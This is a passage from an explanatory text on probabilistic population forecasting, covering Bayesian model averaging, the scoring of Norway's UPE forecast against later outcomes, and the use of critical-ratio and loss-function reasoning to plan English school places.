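p(future | data) = Σ p(model | data) × p(future | model, data)

To simulate a model-averaged forecast, a forecaster picks a model at random according to the models' assigned probabilities, draws a trajectory from it, and repeats. Each model's distribution includes parameter and time-series uncertainty.

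Models with stochastic volatility received practically all the posterior probability. The one without autoregressive terms had 82.8 per cent, AR(1) had 12.6, AR(2) 3.1 and AR(3) 1.5. Every model with constant variance or variance shifts had a posterior probability of 0.000 to three decimals.

The AR(1) model includes the model without memory as the special case a₁ = 0, so it can always fit at least as well. It still got less weight because its prior covers many values of a₁ that the data rule out, and these lower its average likelihood. The data were 6.6 times as probable under the model without memory (82.8 / 12.6).

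### The variance of a mixture

Suppose model A forecasts a population of 60 million with a standard deviation of 3 million, and model B forecasts 65 million with a standard deviation of 4 million. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The mean of the mixture is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 65 = 62 million, and its variance has two parts:

average variance = 0.6 × 3² + 0.4 × 4² = 11.8

spread between the means = 0.6 × (60 − 62)² + 0.4 × (65 − 62)² = 6.0

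The total variance is 17.8, so the standard deviation is 4.2 million, larger than that of either model. If both models had a mean of 62 million, the variance between the means would be zero and the standard deviation would be 3.4 million, which is between the standard deviations of the two models. Averaging therefore gives a wider forecast than both models only when their means differ.

For England and Wales, the 27 models give nearly the same central forecast, because none of them has a drift and all start from the latest growth rate. They differ mostly in how wide their forecasts are. The averaged forecast closely resembles that of the top model alone.

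An earlier version of the study, *What Do Bayesian Methods Offer Population Forecasters?* (Abel, Bijak and colleagues, 2010), gave different forecasts when one model was selected and when the models were averaged. It used 18 models, all with a drift and none with variance shifts. The drift was slightly negative in the models with constant variance and slightly positive in those with stochastic volatility, which give turbulent years less influence. The Akaike information criterion, a common selection rule, selected the AR(5) model with constant variance, which forecast 61.4 million people in 2033. The averaged forecast had a median of 64.0 million and a 60 per cent interval that was a little wider, at 58.9 to 69.3 million compared with 56.8 to 66.3 million.

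### The forecast for 2032

In the 2013 version, the median for 2032 is 62.9 million and the 80 per cent interval runs from 55.2 to 71.6 million. The assumption about variance has a large effect on the intervals. For the models without memory, the 80 per cent intervals for the growth rate in 2032 have these widths:

| Assumption about the shocks | Width of the 80% interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
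| Constant variance | 2.8 |
| Stochastic volatility | 2.3 |
| Random variance shifts | 1.0 |

With constant variance, 25 independent shocks, each with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, give a total standard deviation of 0.22 × √25 = 1.1 points. An 80 per cent interval is 2.56 standard deviations wide, or about 2.8 points. Stochastic volatility gives a narrower interval because the forecast starts from a calm period and volatility returns only gradually to its long-run level. With variance shifts, most trajectories stay calm for a long time.

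Stochastic volatility also gives the forecast long tails, because a few trajectories include a period as turbulent as the wars. The 60 per cent interval for the population in 2032 is 9.0 million wide. If the forecast were normally distributed, the 80 per cent interval would be 13.7 million wide, but it is 16.4 million.

When Abel and colleagues dropped all the stochastic volatility models, the weight moved to two models with variance shifts. The AR(2) model received 55.8 per cent and the model without memory 44.0 per cent. The median barely changed, but the tails became much smaller. In the 2010 version, they kept stochastic volatility but held it at its 2006 level, and the 60 per cent interval for 2033 narrowed from 10.5 to 6.8 million. A user who thinks that wars and pandemics will not recur would prefer the narrower interval, but the data cannot show whether they will.

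The low and high variants for 2033 from the Office for National Statistics, the British statistical agency, were at the 24th and 77th percentiles of the averaged 2010 forecast. So the forecast gave about a 53 per cent chance of an outcome between them.

### Forecasts from shorter series

Abel and colleagues repeated the 2013 exercise with data ending in 1900, 1925, 1950 and 1975, and compared each forecast with the next 25 years. The weights, added up by type of model and in per cent, were:

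| Data end in | Constant variance | Stochastic volatility | Variance shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 14 | 35 | 51 |
| 1925 | 0 | 91 | 9 |
| 1950 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1975 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2007 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The data available in 1900 could not distinguish well between the types of model. Growth rates in several of the following years were in the tails of the forecast, because nothing in the record resembled the First World War. The forecasts from 1925 and 1950 were much wider. Growth fell sharply just after 1950, and the first outcome was near the 5th percentile of that forecast.

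In the forecast starting in 1975, all outcomes fell between the 30th and 70th percentiles, a range that should contain only 40 per cent of them. This suggests that the forecast was too wide, though the evidence is weak because successive growth rates are strongly correlated. The models with variance shifts did better for this period. Their forecasts from 1925 and 1950 were wider than the averaged ones because growth had been volatile in the years just before.

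The version with drifts was more sensitive to the year in which the data ended. With series ending in 1977, 1987 and 1997, its median forecasts for 2033 were 37.6, 51.0 and 56.0 million. In the forecast from 1977, the drift extended a long slowdown in growth that then stopped. Actual growth rates still stayed below the 90th percentile of the forecast, but a planner who looked only at the median would have prepared for a shrinking population.

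### Models missing from the list

Posterior model probabilities add up to 1 whether or not any model on the list is right. In the 2010 version, the AR(3) model with constant variance had a probability of 55 per cent when all the candidates had constant variance, and almost zero once models with stochastic volatility were added. Adding a model that nobody has thought of could lower the current favourite's probability just as sharply. All 27 models also assume that the future growth rate depends only on its own past, so none of them allows for, say, a new migration policy.

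Abel and colleagues partly address this by using a varied list of models and testing them on shortened series. Barigou, Goffard and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation*, go further and change how the weights are calculated. They argue that standard model averaging is very sensitive to the priors, tends to put all its weight on one model as data accumulate, and favors models that fit past data over those that forecast well.

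The England and Wales study shows how sensitive model weights are to priors. The prior for a₁ was normal with a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the AR(1) model would have put less prior probability on impossible values, and the factor of 6.6 in favour of the model without memory would have been about 1.7. This would hardly have changed the forecast, because the two models are nearly identical when a₁ is close to zero. The choice between stochastic volatility and variance shifts affects the forecast much more, and the weights of those models also depend on priors, such as the one that makes shifts rare.

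Barigou and colleagues fit each model to all but the most recent years, then weight the models by how well they forecast those recent years. In one version, called stacking, they choose the weights that give the best combined forecast. They tested this with five models of death rates on simulated and real data, and both weighting methods forecast better than standard averaging. Stacking does not assume that one of the models is true, so it is better suited to a list of imperfect models, but it still cannot use a model that is not on the list. If the years set aside were calm, the weights would also favour models with narrow intervals. For England and Wales, weights based on 1976–2000 would probably have favoured models with variance shifts.

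### Births, deaths and migration within the total

A growth rate of 0.6 per cent can come from many births or from many immigrants, with quite different consequences for schools and pensions. A forecast of total growth also ignores the age structure, although the number of women now in their teens helps predict births in ten years' time. Abel and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed modelling births, deaths and migration jointly, which they expected to reduce the uncertainty. Raymer, Abel and Rogers (2011), in *Does specification matter?*, compared a total-growth model with three component models for the North, Midlands and South of England, and found that the choice of model changed both the forecasts and the intervals.

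Four members of the original team and a colleague built the fuller model for the United Kingdom. Wiśniowski, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Population Forecasting*, forecast death rates, fertility rates, emigration rates and numbers of immigrants by single year of age, and combined them with the cohort-component method. To test the model, they used data for 1975–2000 and forecast 2001–2009:

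| Component | Inside 80% interval | Inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death rates | 75% | 89% |
| Fertility rates | 62% | 74% |
| Migration | 37% | 47% |

The migration intervals were far too narrow. The European Union admitted new members in May 2004, and migration then rose faster than past data had suggested. The survey used for the migration figures is also noisy at single ages. Modelling the components separately therefore showed which one caused most of the problems, but did not reduce the uncertainty.

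Wiśniowski and Raymer (2025), in *Multiregional Population Forecasting*, used data up to 2011 to forecast the populations of Australia's states and territories. Their median forecast for the national population in 2016 was 24.06 million. The actual figure was 24.19 million, well inside the middle half of the forecast distribution. They forecast too many young children, because fertility fell after 2011, but this error was partly offset in the total by forecasting slightly too few people aged 20–34 in Victoria.

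Forecasters who model each component of population growth separately still have to choose a model for each one. For British migration, Wiśniowski and colleagues compared a random walk with a model that has a trend, using a standard criterion on which lower scores are better. The trend model scored better on the full data (25,480 against 25,484), and the random walk scored better on the data up to 2000 (18,928 against 18,930). Margins this small are a good reason to average the two models, but the researchers used only the trend model in their population forecast and left averaging for future work. If the components are independent, a forecaster can weight the candidate models for each one separately. With three candidates for each of four components, fitting 12 models would then cover all 81 combinations. A decade later, Wiśniowski and Raymer still selected one model per component, and named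 the computing time needed to test several specifications as a main limitation.

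## A Norwegian forecast checked after twenty years

Most of the researchers above tested their models by hiding recent data and forecasting it. Because they already knew the outcome, they could favor a model that fit it, even unintentionally. A forecast published in advance rules this out, but it can't be checked until years later. Alho and Keilman (2026) checked a stochastic (probabilistic) forecast of Norway's population for 2003–2023 in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*.

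The forecast has the same starting year and subject as the Norwegian part of Uncertain Population of Europe (UPE), a project partly funded by the European Union that forecast the populations of 18 countries from January 2003 to 2050. The UPE team came from Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, and included Alho and Keilman.

### Time series, past errors and experts

The project's final report, the European Commission's *Changing Population of Europe* (2005), describes how the team chose its distributions. It fitted time-series models to long records, measured the errors of old official forecasts in 14 countries, and interviewed four experts. From these it settled on a central value and an 80 per cent interval for each rate in 2049. For Norway they were:

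| Rate in 2049 | Central forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total fertility rate | 1.80 | 1.16–2.80 |
| Life expectancy, men | 83.7 | 79.3–88.2 |
| Life expectancy, women | 87.9 | 83.8–92.2 |
| Net migration per 1,000 people living there in 2000 | 3.5 | 0.9–6.1 |

For fertility, the team used a time-series model with changing variance, which gave Norway an 80 per cent interval 1.4 children wide in 2050. Official forecasts since the 1960s had missed the TFR by 0.3 children on average after 15 years and by 0.4 after 25. The final interval, from 1.16 to 2.80, is 1.6 children wide, but the team narrowed the intervals for nearer years because fertility had recently varied little. One of the two fertility experts objected to using past errors as a guide to future uncertainty, and the other approved. The interval is lopsided because the team treated errors in fertility as percentages. The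 upper limit is the central value multiplied by about 1.55, and the lower limit is the central value divided by about 1.55.

Expert opinion changed the mortality intervals more. The expert thought that medical breakthroughs could extend lives in ways that could not be predicted from past data, so the team widened the model's intervals by about 50 per cent.

The migration data series were short and often poor. A linear trend for all 18 countries together gave more than 5 migrants per 1,000 people by 2050, which the team lowered to 3.5. They took the intervals from an autoregressive model and then narrowed them for countries with good population registers, so the Nordic countries got the narrowest. Some adjustment is justified, because poor records make migration look more erratic than it is. But a good register only makes past migration figures accurate, and future migration can still change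 unexpectedly. The migration expert also thought future migration was less uncertain than past migration, because sharp changes in net migration tend to fade out fairly soon.

A computer program then used the cohort-component method to produce 3,000 trajectories for each country. The random errors in men's and women's life expectancy had a correlation of 0.85, while fertility, mortality and migration were independent of each other. *Population decline postponed in Europe*, by Alho, Alders and colleagues, gives a forecast of 5.75 million people for Norway in 2050, with an 80 per cent interval from 4.84 to 6.76 million.

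The forecast is a predictive distribution, but not a fully Bayesian one, because the team used judgment to weigh the three kinds of evidence instead of updating a prior distribution. The time-series intervals included uncertainty about the models' coefficients, but the final forecast used fixed standard deviations and correlations and made no allowance for error in them. It also assumed the starting population was known exactly.

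### Coverage, sharpness and scores

A forecast can have good coverage without being useful. *Calibeating*, a 2022 paper on testing forecasters, illustrates this with two rain forecasters. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster gives a 100 per cent chance of rain on odd days and 0 per cent on even days. The other gives 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days with a 50 per cent forecast, but only the first helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

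The first forecaster's advantage is sharpness, meaning that the probabilities are concentrated on few outcomes, which for a population forecast means a narrow distribution. A scoring rule has to reward sharpness and punish misses in the right proportion. Statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters get the best average score by stating the distribution they believe in. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (2026), a study of university planning, uses proper rules so that a better score reflects a real gain in prediction.

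Many population forecasts come only as intervals, and for these Keilman uses the interval score. For an 80 per cent interval it is:

score = width of the interval + 10 × distance of the outcome outside the interval

The factor is 2 divided by the probability outside the interval, here 2 / 0.2. Lower scores are better. Suppose next year's births really have a normal distribution with a mean of 60,000 and a standard deviation of 4,000, and three forecasters each publish an "80 per cent" interval:

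| Published interval | Score if there are 61,000 births | Score if there are 64,000 births | Average over all possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57,400–62,600 (overconfident) | 5,200 | 19,200 | 17,600 |
| 54,900–65,100 (right) | 10,200 | 10,200 | 14,000 |
| 49,700–70,300 (too wide) | 20,600 | 20,600 | 20,700 |

The overconfident forecaster gets the better score when births are close to 60,000. With 64,000 births the outcome is 1,400 outside that forecaster's interval, and the score is 5,200 + 10 × 1,400 = 19,200, almost twice that of the wider interval. Over many years the right interval has the lowest average score, but in a single year the wrong forecaster can easily score better. A score is meaningful only when compared with another forecast's score.

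### Births, deaths and migration from age groups

A forecast of Norway's population can be wrong because of births, deaths or migration, and the population total mixes the three. Alho and Keilman separated them by looking at changes in the predicted numbers of people in carefully chosen age groups. The method relies on a bookkeeping identity. For people born in the same years:

number at the end = number at the start − deaths + net migration

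At some ages, either deaths or migration is small. If a country has 40,000 people aged 80–84 and, five years later, 26,000 aged 85–89, about 14,000 people died, because hardly anyone migrates at that age. If 50,000 people aged 20–24 become 56,000 aged 25–29, net migration was about 6,000, because few people die in their twenties. The number of very young children similarly gives the number of recent births. Applying these calculations to every trajectory turns a forecast of population by age into separate distributions for births, deaths and net migration, which a researcher can compare with the recorded figures.

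The outcomes are counts, and Alho and Keilman measure the misfit with the deviance, a statistic suited to counts. It is twice the gap between the log-probability of the observed count under a perfectly fitting model and its log-probability under the forecast. In the simplest case, a Poisson count y with forecast mean μ, it is:

deviance = 2 × [y ln(y / μ) − (y − μ)]

If a forecaster predicts 10,000 deaths and 10,100 occur, the deviance is 1.0. If the forecast is 1,000 and 1,100 occur, it is 9.7. Both forecasts miss by 100 deaths, but chance alone often produces a miss that large when 10,000 deaths are expected, and very rarely when 1,000 are. For Poisson forecasts, the deviance and the logarithmic score rank competing forecasts identically, because they differ only by a factor of two and a term that depends only on the outcome.

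Forecasts of net migration were systematically less accurate than those of births or deaths. Twenty years ahead, the forecast distributions for births were more accurate than those for deaths at 80 and over, but less accurate than those for deaths below 75. Beyond twenty years, accuracy appears to fall much faster for births than for deaths.

The migration result arose because far more workers came to Norway from the Baltic states and Eastern Europe after the European Union's enlargement in 2004 than anyone had forecast. Net migration over the first seven years, 2003–2009, was about 188,000 people by the figures Keilman quotes. The annual average of 27,000, or 6.0 per 1,000 of the population in 2000, was almost at the upper limit that the UPE team had set for 2049. The migration expert had foreseen a boom after the enlargement, but expected it to fade and some of the migrants to return.

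The weak result for births at long horizons fits the way populations renew themselves. Until about 2023, nearly all mothers were immigrants or women already alive in 2003. After that, girls born during the forecast period begin to have children, so errors in the forecast of early births add to the error in the fertility rate. This problem affects forecasts of deaths much later, because almost everyone who will die in the next few decades is already alive. The evaluation stops at 2023, however, so the finding for longer horizons must rest partly on extrapolation.

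Two errors may also have cancelled each other out within the first twenty years. Thomas, Syse and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Accuracy of National Population Projections*, compared Norway's official projections with the actual figures for 1996–2018 and found that the projections consistently overestimated fertility after 2009. If the UPE forecast shared this error, as its central value of 1.8 suggests, it had too many births per woman, but too few women because of the immigration it missed. Its number of births would then be more accurate than either its fertility rate or its number of women.

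Even the recorded figures are uncertain. Statistical agencies correct their population counts for unreported moves and other errors, and these corrections can be larger than the flows. According to Keilman, net migration for the Netherlands in 2003–2009 was 214,000 without the corrections and 17,000 with them. For Norway the two figures differ by only 500, which makes it one of the better countries for checking a forecast.

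### Earlier scores for three countries

Keilman's 2020 evaluation was, to his knowledge, the first to score probabilistic population forecasts against outcomes in the years after their publication. It covers the UPE forecasts for Norway, the Netherlands and France, an official Dutch forecast from 2000, and an older Norwegian forecast starting in 1996.

Keilman and colleagues made the older Norwegian forecast from time series for 1945–1995. Their fertility model allowed absurdly high values in the long run, so they discarded every trajectory in which the TFR went below 0.5 or above 4. They then compared the remaining spread with the errors of twelve official forecasts. After 15 years, the middle two-thirds of the official forecasts' errors spanned 1.1 children, and the matching interval in their forecast spanned 0.9. Both Norwegian forecasts put the population too low from about 2005, for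 the same reason.

Here are their scores 15 years after the start. The first two rows are calculated from the published scores, and all percentages are shares of the forecast population.

| | Forecast from 1996, checked in 2011 | Forecast from 2003, checked in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of 80% interval | about 9% | about 6.5% |
| Actual population above the upper limit by | about 1.4% | about 4.5% |
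| Interval score | 23.1% | 51.3% |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | −3.75 | 2.07 |
| Modified interval score | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Variance-based score (× 1,000) | 4.9 | 6.6 |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score adds the logarithm of the forecast variance to the squared error divided by that variance, so it penalises errors of several standard deviations. Both this score and the interval score clearly favour the older, wider forecast. Keilman nevertheless concludes that the UPE forecast for Norway performed better because it was sharper. That conclusion holds for 2018 on three of the four scores, but by then the older forecast was 22 years old and the UPE forecast was 15.

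It also relies on two rules that are not proper. The variance-based score adds the forecast variance to the squared error, so a forecaster can always improve it by claiming less uncertainty. The modified interval score, in the version Keilman used, multiplies the distance outside the interval by 1 instead of 10 before scaling the whole sum. Moving one limit inwards by 1,000 people reduces the width by 1,000 and adds at most 1,000 to the distance, so a forecaster would do best by publishing an interval of zero width. Both rules can describe how errors grow with the horizon, but they are poor guides to which forecaster judged the uncertainty better.

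In the Netherlands, the 80 per cent intervals from UPE were narrower than the 67 per cent intervals from Statistics Netherlands. The actual population was outside both sets of intervals for a few years before 2011 and then came back inside. The two forecasts did equally well on the Dawid–Sebastiani score.

UPE treated France's starting population as known. It started from 59.6 million people in 2003, but later revisions raised the figure for that year by 467,000. The intervals for the first years were so narrow that this error alone invalidated them. Shifting the whole forecast up by the revision lowers the Dawid–Sebastiani score for 2005 from 49.6 to 5.2. France has no population register and has to revise its estimates after censuses, so Keilman recommends a random starting population where the count is in doubt.

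The Norwegian forecast for 2010 was worst for young children, young adults and the elderly, where births, migration and deaths have their largest effects. It was best at ages 10–19 and 55–74. Those good scores would not have lasted. Seven years after the start, for example, all 10-year-olds had been born before the forecast period, but after twenty years all of them had been born during it.

### What one country's history can prove

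Twenty years of Norwegian population figures provide far fewer than twenty independent tests of the forecast. Immigrants it did not include in 2007 were still missing from it in 2008 and, unless they left or died, in 2023. If the errors in successive years have a correlation of 0.9, the average of twenty of them is about as uncertain as the average of two independent ones. Checking births, deaths and migration separately helps, because an error in one year's flow does not automatically carry over to the next, but a wave of migration still lasts several years.

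With so little independent information, a good result is very weak evidence of calibration. A correct 80 per cent interval contains the outcome with probability 0.80, and a badly overconfident interval, half as wide, still contains it with probability 0.48 if the distribution is normal. A single outcome inside the forecast interval is therefore only 1.7 times as likely if the forecast is correct as if it is overconfident to that degree.

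Fifteen years after its start, the UPE forecast for Norway was about three standard deviations too low. If the stated distribution had been right, a miss at least that large in either direction would have had a probability of about 0.2 per cent. Norway is one of 18 countries in the project, which makes a large miss somewhere more likely, but even among 18 independent countries the chance of at least one such miss is only about 4 per cent. The Norwegian interval was therefore very probably too narrow, and the migration figures show the main reason. They do not show whether the team's general method gives intervals that are too narrow or whether the error lay in the decision to trust countries with good registers.

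Testing the method itself requires many outcomes. A common check is to find the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. Even 18 independent countries would allow only a rough test. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 97 per cent chance of getting between 11 and 17 outcomes inside the 80 per cent intervals, but a forecaster whose intervals covered only 65 per cent would average about 12, which is also within that range. And European countries are not independent, since the enlargement that raised migration to Norway also upset Wiśniowski and colleagues' forecast of British migration.

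## School places decided from a births forecast

A forecast interval that is too narrow does harm only when someone acts on the forecast. Education authorities act on births forecasts because new schools take years to plan and children start at about four. In England, a child born between September 2025 and August 2026 will normally start reception, the first year of primary school, in September 2030. A planner estimating primary pupil numbers for 2030 in the summer of 2026 can count births that have already happened, and most of the uncertainty comes from families moving in and out. By 2033, three of the seven year groups will consist of children not yet born in summer 2026, and by 2037 all seven will, so the decision to build a school depends more on the births forecast the longer the building has to serve.

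### One more place

Suppose that each missing place costs c_u and each empty place costs c_o, where u stands for predicting too little (under) and o for predicting too much (over). The loss function is:

loss = c_u × (pupils − places) if there are more pupils than places

loss = c_o × (places − pupils) if there are more places than pupils

Now take a planner who has Q places on the drawing board and wonders whether to add one more. Let F(Q) be the probability that the number of pupils turns out to be Q or lower. With probability 1 − F(Q) a child will need the extra place, which then saves c_u. With probability F(Q) it will stand empty and cost c_o. The extra place is worth adding as long as

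c_u × (1 − F(Q)) > c_o × F(Q)

which is the same as F(Q) < c_u / (c_u + c_o). Each added place raises F(Q), so at some point the two sides balance and the planner should stop. The fraction on the right is the critical ratio. The best number of places is the quantile of the forecast at that ratio, meaning the number that pupils will stay at or below with that probability. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come.

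In an illustrative town, the forecast number of pupils is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 80. Each missing place costs 3 units and each empty place costs 1, so the critical ratio is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

| Places so far | Chance that a child needs one more | Expected saving from one more | Expected cost of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 73% | 2.20 | 0.27 |
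| 1,000 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,054 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,100 | 11% | 0.32 | 0.89 |

The town should build 1,054 places. On average 66 of them will be empty and 12 children will lack one, so the expected cost is 66 + 3 × 12 = 102 units. Some places will be empty in three years out of four, so an auditor who finds empty places cannot conclude from that alone that the town built too many.

The rule works for any distribution. The maternity ward in the first section had the same costs of 3 and 1, and was equally likely to have 900, 1,000 or 1,100 births. The chance of 1,000 births or fewer is 0.67, which is below 0.75, so the hospital should staff for 1,100. Its average loss is then 100, compared with 133 if it staffs for 1,000.

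### The cost of a wrong spread

For a normal forecast, the best number of places is the mean plus z standard deviations, where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with a probability equal to the critical ratio. The lowest possible expected cost is

(c_u + c_o) × standard deviation × φ(z)

with φ(z) the height of the standard normal curve at z. In the town above, this is 4 × 80 × 0.318 = 102. The table compares it with the expected cost of two mistakes, planning on the mean and believing that the standard deviation is 50:

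| | Missing place costs 3, empty place 1 | Missing place costs 19, empty place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical ratio | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Best number of places | 1,054 | 1,132 |
| Expected cost, best number | 102 | 165 |
| Expected cost, planning on the mean | 128 | 638 |
| Expected cost, standard deviation taken as 50 | 105 | 209 |

At a cost ratio of 3 to 1, an interval that is much too narrow adds only 3 per cent to the cost, because the planner builds 1,034 places instead of 1,054 and the cost curve is flat near its lowest point. At 19 to 1, the same mistake adds 26 per cent, because the planner builds 1,082 places, believing the risk of a shortage is 5 per cent when it is 15. Overly narrow intervals do the most damage when the costs are lopsided, because the decision then depends on the tail of the distribution. Overestimating the standard deviation by 30, at 110, also raises the expected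 cost at 19 to 1, to 187, but by less than underestimating it by 30.

The planner with the wrong standard deviation still does better than the one who ignores uncertainty. At 19 to 1, their figures are 209 and 638 respectively. In this example, a rough estimate of the spread therefore gives most of the benefit of an exact one, provided the centre of the forecast is right.

The lowest expected cost is proportional to the standard deviation, so the formula also shows how much a better forecast is worth. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* calls this the value of information, the improvement a decision-maker can expect from extra data. If a survey of young families reduced the standard deviation from 80 to 50, the expected cost would fall from 102 to 64 units at 3 to 1, and from 165 to 103 at 19 to 1. The town should pay up to 38 units for the survey in the first case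 and up to 62 in the second.

### Other loss functions

Many forecasters judge errors by their squares. Under squared loss the expected cost of building a given number of places is

variance + (mean − places)²

and it is lowest at the mean. When missing and empty places cost the same per place, the critical ratio is 0.5 and the best choice is the median. For a normal forecast the mean and the median coincide, but for others they can be far apart. Suppose a town will have 900 pupils if a developer drops a planned housing estate, which has a probability of 0.8, and 1,400 if the estate goes ahead. The mean is 1,000, a number of pupils that the town will certainly not have. With equal costs the best choice is 900 places, and at 3 to 1 it is still 900. At 19 to 1 it jumps to 1,400.

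In all these examples the hundredth missing place costs as much as the first. Often it costs more, since a school can squeeze in ten extra children but not a hundred. The linear-exponential loss allows for this:

loss = exp(b × (pupils − places)) − b × (pupils − places) − 1

With b above zero, the loss from a shortage grows almost exponentially and the loss from a surplus grows almost in a straight line. If b is 0.02, a shortage of 80 places costs 2.35 and a surplus of 80 costs 0.80. For a normal forecast, the average of the exponential term is exp(b × (mean − places) + b² × variance / 2), and the expected loss is lowest when that exponent is zero. The best choice is therefore

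places = mean + b × variance / 2

or 1,000 + 0.01 × 6,400 = 1,064 in the town. The safety margin now grows with the variance instead of the standard deviation. A planner who takes the standard deviation as 50 cuts the margin from 64 places to 25, whereas under the 3-to-1 linear costs the same mistake cuts it from 54 to 34.

*Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* also warns against converting the best prediction of one quantity into a prediction of another. If the town has 1,000 places and expects 1,000 pupils, the shortage calculated from the mean is zero. The expected shortage is 32 places, because spare places in some years do not offset shortages in others.

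The rule of lowest expected cost treats a certain bill of 100 units and a one-in-ten chance of a bill of 1,000 as equally bad, but a town that could not afford the larger bill would not. A planner can allow for this risk aversion with a loss function that makes large total costs count more than proportionally before averaging. Squaring the total cost, for example, makes a bill of 300 count nine times as much as a bill of 100. At a cost ratio of 3 to 1, this raises the best number of places from 1,054 to 1,069, because the largest bills come from shortages. Caution belongs in the loss function rather than the forecast, because if the forecaster raises the figures to be safe and the planner then adds a margin, the town pays for the same caution twice and nobody can tell how much caution it has bought.

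### From shortage to surplus in England

English primary schools have experienced both kinds of error within twenty years. According to the National Audit Office's *Capital funding for new school places* (2013), local authorities cut primary places by 5 per cent between 2003/04 and 2009/10 because pupil numbers were falling. But births rose by 22 per cent between 2001 and 2011, the largest ten-year increase since the 1950s. In May 2012 England still needed 240,000 more primary places by 2014/15. The number of infants in classes of 31 or more had risen from 23,200 to 47,300 in five years, and parents appealed against 4.8 per cent of infant admissions, up from 1.7 per cent six years earlier.

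Members of Parliament blamed the Department for Education. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which produced the *Capital funding for new school places report* (2013), said that the department had failed to identify the rising demand in time. The children who started school in 2011 had been on the birth register for four years, so this failure had little to do with the difficulty of forecasting births.

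The National Audit Office's *Capital funding for schools* reports that the Department for Education and local authorities then created 599,000 primary and secondary places between 2010 and 2015, for £7.5 billion. Births peaked in 2012 and primary pupil numbers in 2018/19. In May 2025, according to the Department's *School capacity* (2026), there were 4.95 million primary places and 4.28 million pupils. Schools had 680,000 unfilled primary places, about 14 per cent of the total and the most since the series began in 2009/10. For most of the previous decade there had been around 450,000.

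The surplus of places will probably grow. The Department for Education projects in *National pupil projections* (2026) that the number of nursery and primary pupils will fall by 473,000, from 4.42 million in 2026 to 3.95 million in 2031. If nobody removed any places, more than a million would then be empty. The Office for National Statistics reports in *Births in England and Wales* (2026) that there were 585,396 births in England and Wales in 2025, 1.6 per cent fewer than in 2024. It puts England's total fertility rate for 2025 at 1.39, down from 1.42.

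The projection is one path with variants around it, and the variants are a poor guide to its uncertainty. The Department for Education's projection of nursery and primary pupils in 2030 fell by 184,000 in a single year, after the Office for National Statistics lowered its assumptions about future migration and fertility. That revision is larger than the gap between the low and high population variants for children of the same ages in 2031, which is about 170,000. The Department has also shortened its projections from ten years to five, citing uncertainty about migration. This is an honest response to uncertainty, but local authorities have to plan further ahead because a school opened in 2028 will still be standing in 2058.

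Despite a national surplus of places and falling pupil numbers, the Department for Education estimates that some areas will need another 26,000 primary places by 2029/30, beyond those already planned. Suppose ten towns each have the forecast used above. If each plans alone at 3 to 1, each adds a margin of 54 places, or 540 in total. If the forecast errors were independent and any child could attend any school, the errors would partly cancel and a margin of 171 would be enough for all ten. Children need places near home, so towns can't pool places this way, which is one reason some surplus is unavoidable. The surplus is also unevenly spread. Schools Week's *Pupil numbers expected to fall faster than previously predicted* reports that the Education Policy Institute, a research organisation, found that one in three councils expect more than a fifth of primary places to be unfilled within a year.

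### What is a missing place worth?

For 2025, the Department for Education's *Cost of additional school places* gives the average cost of creating a primary place as £25,089 in a new school, £21,014 in a permanent extension and £9,935 in a temporary one. The figures come from projects between 2015/16 and 2017/18, adjusted for region and inflation. According to the department's *Local authority school places scorecards 2024*, official guidance recommends using them to work out how much housing developers should contribute.

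These prices give a rough critical ratio. Suppose an unneeded permanent place wastes its full cost of £21,014. If the town builds too few, it puts the extra children into temporary classrooms at £9,935 each and adds permanent places later at today's price. Then c_u is £9,935, c_o is £21,014, and the critical ratio is 0.32. The town with an expected 1,000 pupils should build only 963 places.

If only building costs are counted, England should lean towards building too few places. For the ratio to be 3 to 1, a missing place would have to cost £63,000, of which about £53,000 would have to represent crowded classes, long journeys to school and parents' lost choice. The Department's figures include no cost for these harms. The right safety margin therefore depends on how highly they are valued, and having no margin is justified only if that value is very low.

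When the Department planned its budget around 2010, it assumed a surplus of at least 5 per cent of places, to allow for operational flexibility and some parental choice. The margin was therefore more than insurance against forecast errors, but it can still be translated into how much worse a missing place is than an empty one. With 1,000 expected pupils, a 5 per cent surplus means about 1,053 places. If the standard deviation of the forecast is 80, that is the best number when a missing place is three times as bad as an empty one. If the standard deviation is 50, it is the best number when a missing place is six times as bad. A uniform percentage therefore gives more protection where the forecast is more reliable. In 2012, 19 local authorities, 16 of them in London, had a surplus of less than 5 per cent. The National Audit Office points out that the law did not oblige them to keep any surplus.

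Closing places differs from building them because the construction cost is already spent, so keeping an unneeded place costs only its upkeep. Suppose upkeep comes to £2,000 per place over the planning period, an invented figure. If the town closes a place and then needs it again, it pays £9,935 for a temporary classroom plus £21,014 for a new permanent place. The critical ratio is then 30,949 / 32,949 = 0.94, and the town should not go below 1,124 places. The same forecast of 1,000 pupils justifies building only up to 963 places, so a town with between 963 and 1,124 should neither build nor close. This supports Raftery's similar advice on school closures, and it suggests that the cuts of 2003/04 to 2009/10 were riskier than they looked. Where more than a fifth of places are empty, however, the surplus is larger than this margin, and some closures make sense even with such unequal costs.

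Keyfitz mentions declining school attendance as a case in which forecasters were accurate but nobody acted on the forecast. A better probability distribution would not solve that problem.

### Muhsam, Hoem and the Wisconsin counties

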